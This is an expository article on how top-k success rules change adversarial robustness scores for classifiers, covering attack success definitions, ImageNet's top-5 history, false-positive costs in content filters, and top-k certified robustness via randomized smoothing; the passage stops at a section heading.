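# Top-k success rules in adversarial robustness tests: what they change and how to report them

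## How success is defined when a classifier's top k guesses count

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, called labels. An image classifier, for example, scores every label for a photograph and outputs the one with the highest score, such as "leopard" or "school bus". The scores also rank the other labels, so a tester can see how high the true label came even when it wasn't first. Top-k accuracy is the share of inputs whose true label is among the k highest-ranked labels. Ordinary accuracy is top-1 accuracy, while top-5 accuracy in effect allows the classifier five guesses.

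Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving right answers when somebody alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers usually test only the first guess. Some count a success if the true label is anywhere in the top k guesses, which makes the classifier look more robust. How useful a correct lower-ranked guess is depends on the application. A photo-tagging app loses little when the right tag comes second, but a filter that blocks harmful inputs based on its first guess will let one through if "harmful" comes second.

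Sawada, Kaneko and Sagi, in *Trade-offs in Top-k Classification Accuracies on Losses for Deep Learning*, define the top-k prediction as the set of labels with the k largest outputs. The top-k error on an input is 1 if the true label is outside that set and 0 if it is inside. They say this matters in practice because people often use the set as a list of candidates to combine with other knowledge, and a list without the right answer doesn't help them. If two labels have equal scores at the cut-off, the definition does not specify which one belongs in the set. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, include every label that scores at least as high as the kth, so a tie can make the set larger than k.

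### Attacks, and two ways to count them

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes an adversarial example as an input changed very slightly to make a classifier get it wrong, often so slightly that a person does not notice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls using such inputs against a deployed system an evasion attack.

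Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. Suppose C(x) is the classifier's first guess on input x, y is the true label and x′ is the altered input. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack aims for C(x′) ≠ y, which any wrong answer satisfies. A targeted attack aims for C(x′) = y*, where y* is a wrong label the attacker picked beforehand. The targeted goal is harder, since any attack that reaches it also reaches the untargeted goal. A defence that holds only against targeted attacks therefore supports a weaker claim than one that holds against untargeted attacks, as *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) points out.

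Robust accuracy is accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack meets the stated success rule. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) treats the two as different ways of reporting the same information. This is right for untargeted attacks if the classifier was correct on every test image before the attack, because the two rates then add up to 100%. Researchers often choose test images to meet this condition. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), for example, uses 5,000 ImageNet images that all the models under study already classified correctly.

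For targeted attacks, the attack's success rate and the classifier's accuracy need not add up to 100%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* evaluated a defence that its designers had tested only on targeted attacks. Under the paper's strongest attack, the classifier gave the attacker's target label on 98.6% of images and the true label on 0.6%. On the remaining 0.8% it gave some other label, which counts as an error but not as a successful targeted attack.

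### Why ImageNet counted five guesses

The practice of counting five guesses comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and its yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) explains the reason. Labelling every object in every picture would have cost too much, so each picture has one label. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the picture alone doesn't show which of the two a program should name. The organisers therefore let each program return up to five labels and counted the answer as correct if any of them matched.

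The organisers also tried two other measures. Top-1 error was based only on the first label. Hierarchical error penalised confusing a dog with a container ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the contestants in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error because it was the simplest and best suited to the data. However, those rankings came from ordinary photographs. An attacker can choose the mistakes and may push the true label to second place or to nine-hundredth, so the three measures may not agree under attack.

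The problem the organisers had in mind is real, and larger than it looked. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had annotators examine 10,000 of the images and found that more than a fifth showed objects from at least two classes. In nearly a third of those, the official label was not the object most annotators considered the main one. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) add that some classes are practically duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook". Pictures of desktop computers usually show a monitor and a keyboard too, and they estimate that a program naming one of the correct objects at random would match the official label only about 30% of the time. In the newest relabelling, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) covered all 50,000 validation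 images and found that 33.3% had several valid labels and about 12% had a wrong original label. They acknowledge that part of the rise since 2020 comes from how hard the annotators looked.

These projects also offer a different solution. Beyer and colleagues collected a set of valid labels for each image and counted a first guess as correct if it was in the set. Tsipras and colleagues did much the same, and the roughly ten-point accuracy gap between one-object and many-object pictures almost disappeared. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), missing labels explain up to 60% of first-guess errors, as when a picture labeled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence and the classifier names one of those. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) also treats pairs like "laptop" and "notebook computer" as interchangeable.

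Multi-label scoring accepts any of several right answers but allows only one guess, whereas top-5 scoring allows five guesses at a single right answer. Tsipras and colleagues checked whether the extra guesses were helping in the way the contest organisers intended by examining images where the official label was in the top five but not first. For recent models, the first guess named another object in the picture in only about 20% of these cases. Some of the rest will be near-duplicate labels, but many must be plain errors about a picture of one thing. Multi-label scoring is lenient too, since a picture with six valid labels is easier to get right than a picture with one. Volkov and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test on crops that contain exactly one annotated object.

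A second argument for counting extra guesses would remain even with better labels. Leino and Fredrikson hold that some mistakes are understandable even when an adversary caused them, such as taking a leopard for a jaguar. Kurakin and colleagues likewise found it uninteresting when an attack made a model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. But a top-k score does not depend on which labels rank above the correct one, so a picture of a leopard earns the same credit whether "leopard" ranks second behind "jaguar" or behind "sofa".

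### Four success rules

There are four success rules, because there are two kinds of attack and each can be judged on the classifier's top guess or on its top k guesses. Let r be the true-label rank, the position of the true label in the classifier's ranking after the attack, counting from 1. Let t be the position of the label the attacker wants in the same ranking.

| Rule | The attack succeeds if | How the classifier looks |
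|---|---|---|
| Untargeted top-1 | r > 1 | Baseline for untargeted attacks |
| Top-k miss | r > k | At least as robust as under untargeted top-1 |
| Targeted top-1 | t = 1 | Baseline for targeted attacks |
| Relaxed targeted | t ≤ k | At most as robust as under targeted top-1 |

The last column follows from the inequalities. If r is greater than k, it is also greater than 1, so every success under the top-k miss rule is also a success under the untargeted top-1 rule, but not the reverse. If t equals 1, it is no greater than k, so every targeted top-1 success is also a success under the relaxed rule, which can therefore only add to the attacker's score. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, also observe that raising k makes the untargeted task harder and the targeted task easier. They call an untargeted attack successful when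 the rank is "larger than or equal to k", which works only if the top label has rank 0. If ranks started at 1, every attack would count as a success at k = 1, including one that did nothing.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, reported results that fit all four rules, on 100 images that all five of their networks classified correctly. In one untargeted test, they altered the images to fool ResNet-152 and then tested them on ResNet-101. ResNet-101 ranked the true label first on 13% of the images and in its top five on 43%, so the attack succeeded on 87% under the top-1 rule and 57% under the top-5 miss rule. In a targeted test, they altered the images to fool the other four networks and then tested them on ResNet-152. The target label ranked first on 38% and in the top five on 87%. Counting five guesses instead of one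 lowered the attack's success rate by 30 points in the untargeted test and raised it by 49 in the targeted one. Each point is a single image, so the exact figures are rough, but the gaps are too wide to be noise.

Under the relaxed rule, a targeted attack can succeed even when the classifier's top answer is correct, because the target label can rank third while the true label stays first. The 87% in the targeted test therefore does not measure the share of images that ResNet-152 got wrong.

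### One image under all four rules

Take an invented classifier that knows five labels, and a photograph of a leopard. The attacker wants the answer "sofa".

| Rank | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leopard (0.70) | jaguar (0.40) |
| 2 | jaguar (0.15) | leopard (0.27) |
| 3 | cheetah (0.08) | sofa (0.18) |
| 4 | sofa (0.05) | cheetah (0.10) |
| 5 | school bus (0.02) | school bus (0.05) |

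After the attack, r = 2 and t = 3. With k = 1, the top-k miss rule is the same as untargeted top-1, and the attack succeeds because "leopard" is no longer the first guess. The relaxed targeted rule is likewise the same as targeted top-1, and the attack fails because the first guess is "jaguar", not the attacker's target, "sofa".

Setting k = 3 flips the two relaxed verdicts but leaves the two top-1 verdicts unchanged. "Leopard" is still among the first three guesses, so the attack fails under the top-3 miss rule. "Sofa" has reached the first three, so the attack succeeds under the relaxed targeted rule. The same altered photograph and list of scores can therefore count as a success or a failure depending on the rule, which a results table may mention only in its caption.

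If the attacker had wanted "jaguar" instead, the relaxed rule with k = 3 would have counted the unmodified picture as a success, because "jaguar" already ranked second. A relaxed targeted test means little unless the target label starts outside the top k. Liu and colleagues hand-picked targets whose meanings were far from that of the true label, and Kurakin and colleagues, in one of their attacks, targeted the label to which the classifier gave the lowest probability. Both methods mostly avoid the problem.

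### Whose success a top-k hit is

"Top-5 success" can mean success for the classifier or for the attacker. In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to push the true label out of the top k, so the classifier succeeds if that label stays in. Under the relaxed targeted rule, the attacker succeeds if the false label they chose is in the top k. Zhang and colleagues use "interest class" for both the true label in untargeted attacks and the wanted label in targeted ones. A larger rank number for the interest class therefore means a stronger attack if it is untargeted and a weaker one if it is targeted.

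A true label in the top k counts as a success for the attacker only when the attacker is trying to learn that label. NIST classes such attempts as privacy attacks. These include data reconstruction, in which the attacker infers the content of training data, and attribute inference, in which the attacker infers a sensitive fact about a person in that data. Model inversion, which works backwards from a model's outputs to private facts about its inputs or training data, also belongs in this group. If an attacker wants to know which of ten diagnoses a patient has, a list of three that contains the right one is a partial success. Applying the same rule to evasion attacks would count the attacker's failures as successes.

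### Ranked labels, repeated attempts, and what a filter does

The letter k can also mean the number of attempts. A top-k rule looks at the k highest-ranked labels that the classifier gives for one altered input, whereas an attacker with k attempts submits k altered inputs, or k queries, and succeeds if any of them works. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks that only query a model from outside, notes that the definition of a successful adversarial example varies from paper to paper, and that some papers require success within a fixed budget of queries. Such a budget limits attempts, not the number of labels considered. Under the top-k miss rule, considering more labels can only help the classifier, while allowing more attempts can only help the attacker. Zhang and colleagues write "ASR@k" for attack success judged on ranked labels, which a reader used to seeing "@k" for k attempts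 could easily misread. A test can use both numbers, for example by allowing ten attempts, each judged under a top-5 miss rule.

The definition of success also depends on what a filter does with an input after scoring it. A filter blocks an input when it refuses it as harmful, and abstains when it gives no label because the classifier cannot label the input reliably. Leino and Fredrikson's classifier has an extra output for abstaining, which it returns when it cannot guarantee any set of labels against small changes to the input. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that abstains in a looser sense, by passing pages it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made with simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The detector had neither blocked nor cleared those pages, so whether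 the attacks succeeded depended on what the analysts did next.

A filter that acts on its first guess lets a harmful input through when "harmful" ranks second, even though top-2 scoring counts that as a hit. An operator could change the filter to block whenever "harmful" appears among the first k labels. The top-k score would then describe what the filter does, but the filter would also block more harmless inputs.

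## What relaxing the rule does by arithmetic alone

Several effects of a top-k rule are partly a matter of counting, including how many more harmless inputs such a filter would block. These effects hold for any classifier under any attack, so part of a score's rise from top-1 to top-5 may have nothing to do with how good the classifier is.

### A larger k never lowers the score

Top-k robust accuracy never falls as k grows, as long as the tester breaks ties the same way throughout. The five highest-ranked labels include the four highest-ranked ones, so an input that counts as correct at k = 4 also counts as correct at k = 5. Once k reaches C, the number of classes, every label is on the list and the score is 100%. *Classification Under Ambiguity* (Lorieul, Joly and Shasha, 2021) describes such a predictor, which always returns every class, as very accurate but completely uninformative.

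Top-k accuracy still can't be lower than top-1 accuracy if the attacker adapts to k, provided the attacker finds a working alteration whenever one exists, because every top-k miss is also a top-1 error. Real attacks can miss working alterations, so a tester who runs a separate attack for each k may measure top-5 accuracy below top-1 accuracy. In that case the top-1 attack missed alterations that the top-5 attack found, and the top-1 figure is too high.

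### What a random ranking scores

If a classifier orders C labels at random, the true label is equally likely to be in any of the C positions, so it is in the top k with probability k/C. This probability is 0.5% for top-5 of 1,000 classes, which is small enough to ignore, but 31.25% for top-5 of 16 classes. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) uses 16 classes to test content filters, merging 207 ImageNet classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "boat".

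A classifier that ignores the picture and always returns the same five labels also scores 31.25%, but only if all 16 classes count equally. In the merged set, 109 of the 207 original classes are dogs and 49 are birds. Without weighting, the list "dog, bird, van or truck, bottle, cat" would include the right label for 179 of the 207, or 86% of the pictures. Stimberg and colleagues weight the images so that each of the 16 classes contributes equally, which brings that list's score back down to 31.25%.

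To correct for chance, suppose a classifier ranks the true label first on a share s of inputs and ranks at random on the rest. Its top-k accuracy R is then s + (1 − s)k/C. Solving for s gives

s = (R − k/C) / (1 − k/C),

which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for a perfect score. A top-5 accuracy of 50% corresponds to s = 0.50 with 1,000 classes but only 0.27 with 16. Unlike raw accuracy, s can fall as k grows. With 16 classes, a model that scores 60% at top-1 and 70% at top-5 goes from 0.57 to 0.56, so the extra ten points are slightly less than luck alone would have added. Nor is zero the minimum. An attacker works against the classifier and can push the true label lower than a random ranking would, which makes s negative.

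### Inputs that must survive three alterations

Attackers often try several alterations of the same image. Stimberg and colleagues imitate this with a form of worst-case accuracy, counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all three alterations in a test set. Luck seems to matter little under such a strict rule. If the classifier ranked the 16 labels at random, independently for each altered copy, the chance of the true label making the top five all three times would be (5/16)³, or about 3%.

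But if the classifier returns the same ranking for every input, the true label is in all three lists or in none, and the score is still 31.25%. At the other extreme, the three lists of five could share no labels, since together they would use only 15 of the 16. No label would then be in all three, and the score would be zero.

The chance level depends on how much the three lists overlap. If m labels appear in all three lists for an image, a true label picked at random is among them with probability m/16, so the chance level is the average of m/16 across images. With a fixed ranking m is always 5, and with independent rankings it averages about 0.49. The three rankings in a real test come from one model's outputs on three versions of one picture, so they are likely to be similar. A tester who allows 3% for luck, the figure for independent rankings, is therefore probably allowing too little.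 Counting the labels that appear in all three lists for each image gives the right figure.

### How two models can swap places

Raising k increases every model's score, but by different amounts. The invented figures below show how often each of two models ranks the true label in its top k on the same attacked inputs.

| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% |
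| 4 | 69% | 82% |
| 5 | 70% | 90% |

Model A is 12 points ahead at k = 1 and 20 points behind at k = 5. When A's first guess is wrong, the true label is usually far down its ranking, whereas B tends to rank the true label near the top even when its first guess is wrong. B is the better choice for someone who reads five suggestions, but a filter that acts on the first guess gets 52% of inputs wrong with B and 40% with A. The choice of k can change which model comes out ahead unless one is at least as good as the other at every k. Readers can check this only if the tester publishes the results for every k.

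Sawada and colleagues produced a similar trade-off on unattacked images by changing how they trained a network. The usual training method, cross entropy, penalises the network according to how little probability it gives the true label. Ranking the true label second can therefore be penalised almost as heavily as ranking it fiftieth, and training may let the true label fall from second place on hard examples in order to raise it to first on others. Their alternative groups the top k labels and largely stops penalising mix-ups among them. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, cross entropy had the best top-1 accuracy, while the alternative had better top-5 accuracy in all but one of their set-ups. To include the right label 99% of the time, one network needed a list of 33 labels with cross entropy and 25 with the alternative.

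Such trade-offs depend on the data. Sawada and colleagues built an artificial problem with six classes spaced around a circle, each with a second, smaller cluster of points. Cross entropy performed best at both top-1 and top-2 when a class's two clusters were less than 45 degrees apart, but not at top-2 when they were 60 degrees or more apart. Two of the leading models in Stimberg and colleagues' benchmark also swap ranks between k = 1 and k = 5.

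### The price in false alarms

So far a longer list has had no downside, but it does in a filter, where each label on the list is a claim that the input breaks a policy. Suppose a platform has C content policies, such as bans on weapons and fraud, and its filter flags each input for the k policies that the classifier ranks highest. Suppose too that the test set holds N inputs, each breaking exactly one policy, and that every policy is broken by the same number of inputs.

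The filter raises kN flags. The right policy is among them for a share R of the inputs, where R is the top-k accuracy, so RN flags are correct and (k − R)N are false. Each input could be wrongly flagged for C − 1 policies, which makes N(C − 1) opportunities for a false flag. Because the set is balanced, each policy has an equal share of these opportunities, and the mean false-positive rate per policy is

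(k − R) / (C − 1).

Random ranking is a useful check on the formula. Substituting its recall, R = k/C, gives a false-positive rate of k/C as well. The two rates should be equal because random flags carry no information.

With 16 policies, raising k from 1 to 5 increases Model B's recall from 48% to 90% and its false-positive rate from 3.5% (0.52/15) to 27% (4.1/15). A better classifier would barely lower that rate, because at least four of the five flags on every input are false. The rate would be 26.7% even with a top-5 accuracy of 100%, and 33.3% with the worst possible classifier. Stimberg and colleagues also warn that top-5 scoring over 16 classes suits only filters for which over-triggering is not a concern. With 1,000 policies the rate would be only 0.4%, but each input would still get at least four false flags.

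The balanced set makes the filter look better than it is in one respect, because every input in it should receive one flag. A harmless input should receive none, but the filter gives it k false flags. If the filter blocks whatever it flags, it blocks every harmless input, even at k = 1.

### One class for harmless inputs

Adding one "harmless" class, and blocking an input only if a harmful class appears in the top k, works as intended only at k = 1. The filter then passes an input when "harmless" comes first. At any larger k it blocks every input, because the top k labels are all different and only one of them can be "harmless". Recall and the false-positive rate are then both 100%, whatever the classifier's scores. With h harmless classes, the filter blocks every input once k is greater than h.

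An operator could instead reverse the rule and pass an input whenever "harmless" is in the top k. The share of harmless inputs that pass is then the top-k accuracy on those inputs, so false alarms become rarer as k grows. Recall falls, however, because more harmful inputs pass too. Suppose a picture of a gun scores 0.90 for "weapons", 0.04 for "harmless" and less for every other policy. At k = 2 the filter lets it through, although the classifier's top label is correct. An attacker only has to get "harmless" into the top k, which is the relaxed targeted rule with "harmless" as the target.

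When a classifier has only two labels, "harmful" and "harmless", both are always in the top 2. With k = 2, a rule that blocks any input with "harmful" in its top k therefore blocks everything, and a rule that passes any input with "harmless" in its top k passes everything. Top-2 accuracy is 100% in both cases.

### Why a threshold can flag nothing

These difficulties come from fixing the number of labels. A score threshold instead flags every label that scores above a set value, which may be none. If the scores cover only harmful policies and must add up to 1, at least one of 16 is always 1/16 or more, so the threshold must be above 1/16 for the list to be empty. Lorieul and colleagues compare the two approaches at the same average list length, which is fair because a longer list is more likely to contain the answer. Apart from ties, the best rule for a given average length is a threshold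 on the true probabilities. It is never worse than the best fixed-length list, because listing exactly k labels every time is one way to average k.

In one of their examples, a third of the inputs clearly belong to one class, a third could equally be either of two, and a third could equally be any of three. A fixed list of two labels misses the answer a third of the time in the last group, which is one input in nine overall. A threshold returns one, two or three labels depending on the input, so it still averages two labels per input but never misses the answer. The threshold has no advantage when a single cut-off separates the kth label from the next one on every input.

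The guarantee assumes correct probabilities, and an attacker tries to make the scores wrong. For a filter, the more important difference is that the average length need not be a whole number. If one input in a hundred should be flagged, the right average is about 0.01 flags per input, but the smallest fixed k that keeps the filter on is 1.

Face search is already used both to produce ranked lists of candidates and to accept matches automatically above a score threshold. *Face Recognition*, a set of NIST slides (Grother, 2026), shows a search that returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. An investigator might review all eight. An automatic system with a threshold of 3.0 keeps only the first, and would have returned nobody if that score had been slightly lower. An earlier NIST evaluation, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), measured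 miss rates with and without a threshold. When searching good portraits against 12 million people, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of searches. With a threshold that limited false alarms to one in a thousand searches for people not in the database, the most accurate algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of the people who were in it, often because the right person ranked first but scored too low. The miss rate in automatic use can therefore be thirty or more times the rank-based miss rate.

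### Comparing at a fixed false-positive rate

Loosening any filter tends to raise both recall and false positives, as happened when Model B moved from k = 1 to k = 5. Its 90% recall at a 27% false-positive rate may reflect a better ranking than another model's 60% at 3%, or just a looser rule. Testers can tell which by setting both filters to the same false-positive rate and comparing recall. A threshold can be adjusted finely enough to do this, but changing k shifts the false-positive rate in large steps.

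Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, follow this procedure for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. They set each threshold so that 1% or 5% of a sample of harmless prompts score above it, then count the attacks that score above it. The more common summary, AUROC, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. It averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator could tolerate. For some kinds of attack, Tehabsim and colleagues found that AUROC was high but few attacks scored above the threshold.

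The false-positive rate also depends on the sample of harmless prompts. With thresholds set for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated collection of instructions, one detector had rates between 11.6% and 27.2% on real users' prompts, depending on the language model. A fixed false-positive rate therefore has to be set on traffic similar to what the filter will receive.

### When harmful inputs are rare

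Even a low false-positive rate can swamp a filter. Suppose one million inputs arrive, 0.1% of them harmful, and the filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful inputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990 false alarms. Of its 10,890 flags, about 8% are right. This share is the filter's precision. If p is the proportion of harmful inputs, then

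precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, vary the rates in the same example. With the filter unchanged, precision is 47.6% if 1% of inputs are attacks and 0.9% if only 0.01% are. At the original base rate of 0.1%, cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%. They recommend reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, since operators rarely know the true one. Whether 8% precision is good enough depends on what happens when an input is flagged. More false alarms can be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call to confirm a large payment, which is a small nuisance, than if it blocks routine calls.

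Differences between filters that look modest on a balanced test can become large differences in precision when positives are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a single detector of AI-generated images with a combination of several. The combination's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher, and if 1% of images were AI-generated, its precision would be 13%, against 57% for the single detector. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for language models that check citations, notes that the base rate does not change which filter has the higher precision, because that depends only on the ratio of recall to false-positive rate, and neither rate depends on how common bad citations are. The base rate does change how high the precision is. If 2% of citations were bad, only 4% of the flags from one model, GPT-5.1, would be right.

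A fixed top-5 rule does far worse on the million inputs above. If the filter flags five harmful policies for every input, it raises five million flags. If each harmful input breaks one policy, even a perfect classifier can get only 1,000 of those flags right, or one in 5,000.

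## Proofs that a label stays in the top k

Attacks can miss alterations that would succeed, so the robust accuracy they measure may be too high. A proof avoids this by covering every alteration up to some size, called the certified radius. Most of these proofs, called certificates, show that the first guess stays the same within that radius. Two groups of researchers have proved looser properties of the top k guesses, and they disagree about what a top-k certificate should guarantee.

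### Voting over noisy copies

The first method, randomized smoothing, works with any classifier. It adds random Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise with standard deviation σ to every number in an input x, runs the classifier on this noisy copy, and records the label. After many repetitions, p_i is the share of noisy copies that received label i. The smoothed classifier ranks the labels by these shares and does not use the original classifier's answer on x itself.

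Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance R, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The noisy copies of the altered input form the same cloud of points as before, shifted by R. If R is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily and no label's share can change much. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, gives the exact limits. If a label or group of labels has share p before the attack, its share afterwards is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, a 50% share can fall to 31% or rise to 69%. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the certificate depends on the classifier only through p, so the method works with any classifier.

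The first guess l is safe as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the highest possible share of its strongest rival, B. Setting the two equal gives the top-1 radius:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

*Position* (2025) describes certificates of this form as the best-performing kind that smoothing has produced.

### From first place to the top k

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the result to the top k. For l to drop out of the top k, k other labels must all overtake it. Raising several labels above l is harder than raising one, because they split the same votes. The proof uses the fact that the smallest of several numbers can't be larger than their average, so if t labels together can reach a share of at most q, at least one of them has no more than q/t.

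Take the k strongest rivals of l, and let S_t be the t weakest of those k, with combined share p(S_t). The certified radius R is the solution of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ) = min over t = 1, …, k of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(S_t)) + R/σ) / t.

The left side is the lowest share l can have after the attack. The right side is the lowest available upper limit on the smallest share among the k rivals. While the left side is larger, at least one of the k rivals has a smaller share than l, so l is in the top k. As R grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the equation has exactly one solution. At k = 1, the only possible t is 1 and the only rival is B. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both sides then gives Φ⁻¹(p_l) − R/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + R/σ, which rearranges to the top-1 formula.

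Suppose "leopard" gets 50% of the votes and "jaguar" and "cheetah" get 25% each, with σ = 0.5. The top-1 radius is 0.169, because a change of that size could bring "leopard" down and "jaguar" up to 36.8%. For k = 2, setting t = 1 gives 0.169 again, because "cheetah" has the same share as "jaguar". Setting t = 2 gives a larger radius of 0.215, because the two rivals can't both overtake "leopard" until its share falls below a third, which takes a change of at least that size.

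### Counting the votes

Exact vote shares would require infinitely many noisy copies, so Jia and colleagues ran 100,000 per image and used the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, to turn the count for l into a lower limit on p_l. The simplest way to limit the rivals' shares is to assume that any rival might hold all the remaining votes. The alternative is to compute a separate upper limit for each rival. With 1,000 labels, giving each limit an error rate of one in a million keeps the chance that any of them is wrong to at most one in a thousand. The equation has no closed-form solution for t above 1, so a program finds R by binary search and rounds down. If it finds no positive radius, it abstains.

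The certificate is therefore a proof with a small, known chance of error from sampling. Sampling also limits the size of the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies vote for the same label, the lower limit on its share is 99.993%, so with σ = 0.5 the top-1 radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

If the limits on the vote shares allow them to add up to 100%, nobody can prove a radius larger than R from those limits alone. For any change larger than R, Jia and colleagues construct a classifier that fits the same limits on the original input but drops l from the top k after the change. They divide the input space with cuts at right angles to the direction of the attack. Label l gets the region that the cloud of noisy copies moves away from, and the k rivals share the region it moves towards, so that each of them ends up ahead of l. Few real classifiers are likely to be laid out this way, and their labels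 may survive larger changes, but proving it would take information beyond the votes.

### What the ImageNet figures contain

Certified top-k accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs whose true label has a certified radius of at least r. Jia and colleagues measured it for a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The last column below, calculated separately, gives the share of votes that guarantees a radius of 0.5 no matter how the other votes are split.

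| k | Certified top-k accuracy at radius 0.5 | Share of votes that is always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 84% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 63% |
| 5 | 62.8% | 51% |

The last column comes from a special case of the theorem. A label with more than 1/(k + 1) of the votes must be in the top k, since k rivals with at least as many votes each would bring the total above 100%. If only p_l is known, the radius is therefore

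R = σ × (Φ⁻¹(p_l) − Φ⁻¹(1/(k + 1))).

Going from k = 1 to k = 5 adds 0.97σ to this radius for any classifier. If the correct label gets 51% of the votes, it already ranks first on the unaltered picture, but its lead may be too small for a top-1 certificate at radius 0.5. Such pictures can account for some of the 16-point rise from top-1 to top-5. Luck explains almost none of the rise with 1,000 classes. It matters more on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, where the certified top-1, top-2 and top-3 accuracies at the same radius were 45.2%, 58.8% and 67.2%.

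A radius of 0.5 is small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by half its range, or every colour value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

### A limited number of changed pixels

Some attackers change a few pixels as much as they like, for instance with a sticker. Turning five pixels from black to white moves an image a distance of 3.9, far beyond the radius above. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, certify against this kind of attack by hiding pixels. Each random copy keeps e of the image's d pixels and replaces the rest with a fixed value. If the attacker changed r pixels, the chance that a copy contains at least one of them is

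Δ = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e),

where C(d, e) is the number of ways to choose e pixels from d. All other copies are the same as before the attack, so no label or group of labels can gain or lose more than Δ. Label l stays in the top k if

p_l − Δ > min over t = 1, …, k of (p(S_t) + Δ) / t.

For ImageNet they keep 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture, so changing five pixels gives Δ = 9.6%. If the votes were again 50%, 25% and 25%, "leopard" would stay first with up to six changed pixels and in the top two with up to nine.

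On 500 ImageNet test images, the method certified a top-1 accuracy of 60.8% and a top-3 accuracy of 69.2% against an attacker who changes five pixels. Converting the earlier distance-based certificate to changed pixels gives a certified top-3 accuracy of only 9.0%. The 69.2% and the earlier 57.8% are for different attackers, so comparing them doesn't show which classifier is more robust. The new bound is tight for k = 1. For larger k, a better proof from the same information could raise the certified number of pixels by at most one.

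### Why an unchanging list is not a relaxation

Leino and Fredrikson start from a different guarantee, that the whole list of k labels stays the same. This seems natural for a deployed classifier that returns k labels, any of which might be right. The guarantee is not looser than the ordinary one, though, because a classifier's second guess may change even if its first never does. Accuracy is different, since a classifier that is accurate at top-1 is also accurate at top-2.

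Suppose a classifier scores three labels, and an attacker who changes the input by no more than the allowed distance can change the gap between any two scores by up to 2 points. The table shows which guarantees hold for three sets of scores.

| Scores for leopard, jaguar, cheetah | First guess fixed | Top-2 list fixed | Relaxed top-2 | "Leopard" stays in the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 2 | Yes | No | Yes: leopard | Yes |
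| 5, 4, 1 | No | Yes | Yes: leopard, jaguar | Yes |
| 4.5, 3, 2 | No | No | No | Yes |

In the first row, "jaguar" can't close the 3-point gap to "leopard", but "cheetah" can overtake "jaguar", which changes the top-2 list. Requiring a fixed top-2 list would therefore reject this picture even though its first guess is secure. Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed top-K rule requires the top-k list to stay fixed for some k no greater than K. It accepts the first row with k = 1 and the second row with k = 2. Every input with a fixed first guess passes, so the rule is a relaxation of top-1 robustness.

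Their printed definition is slightly looser than what they prove, because it lets k differ from one alteration to another. The third row would meet the printed definition. Any alteration that moves "jaguar" into first place leaves the top-2 list unchanged, and any alteration that brings "cheetah" into the top two leaves "leopard" first. But no single list stays the same under every alteration, so a user can't be promised any particular list. The proof and the table both use one k for all alterations.

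### Certifying from score margins

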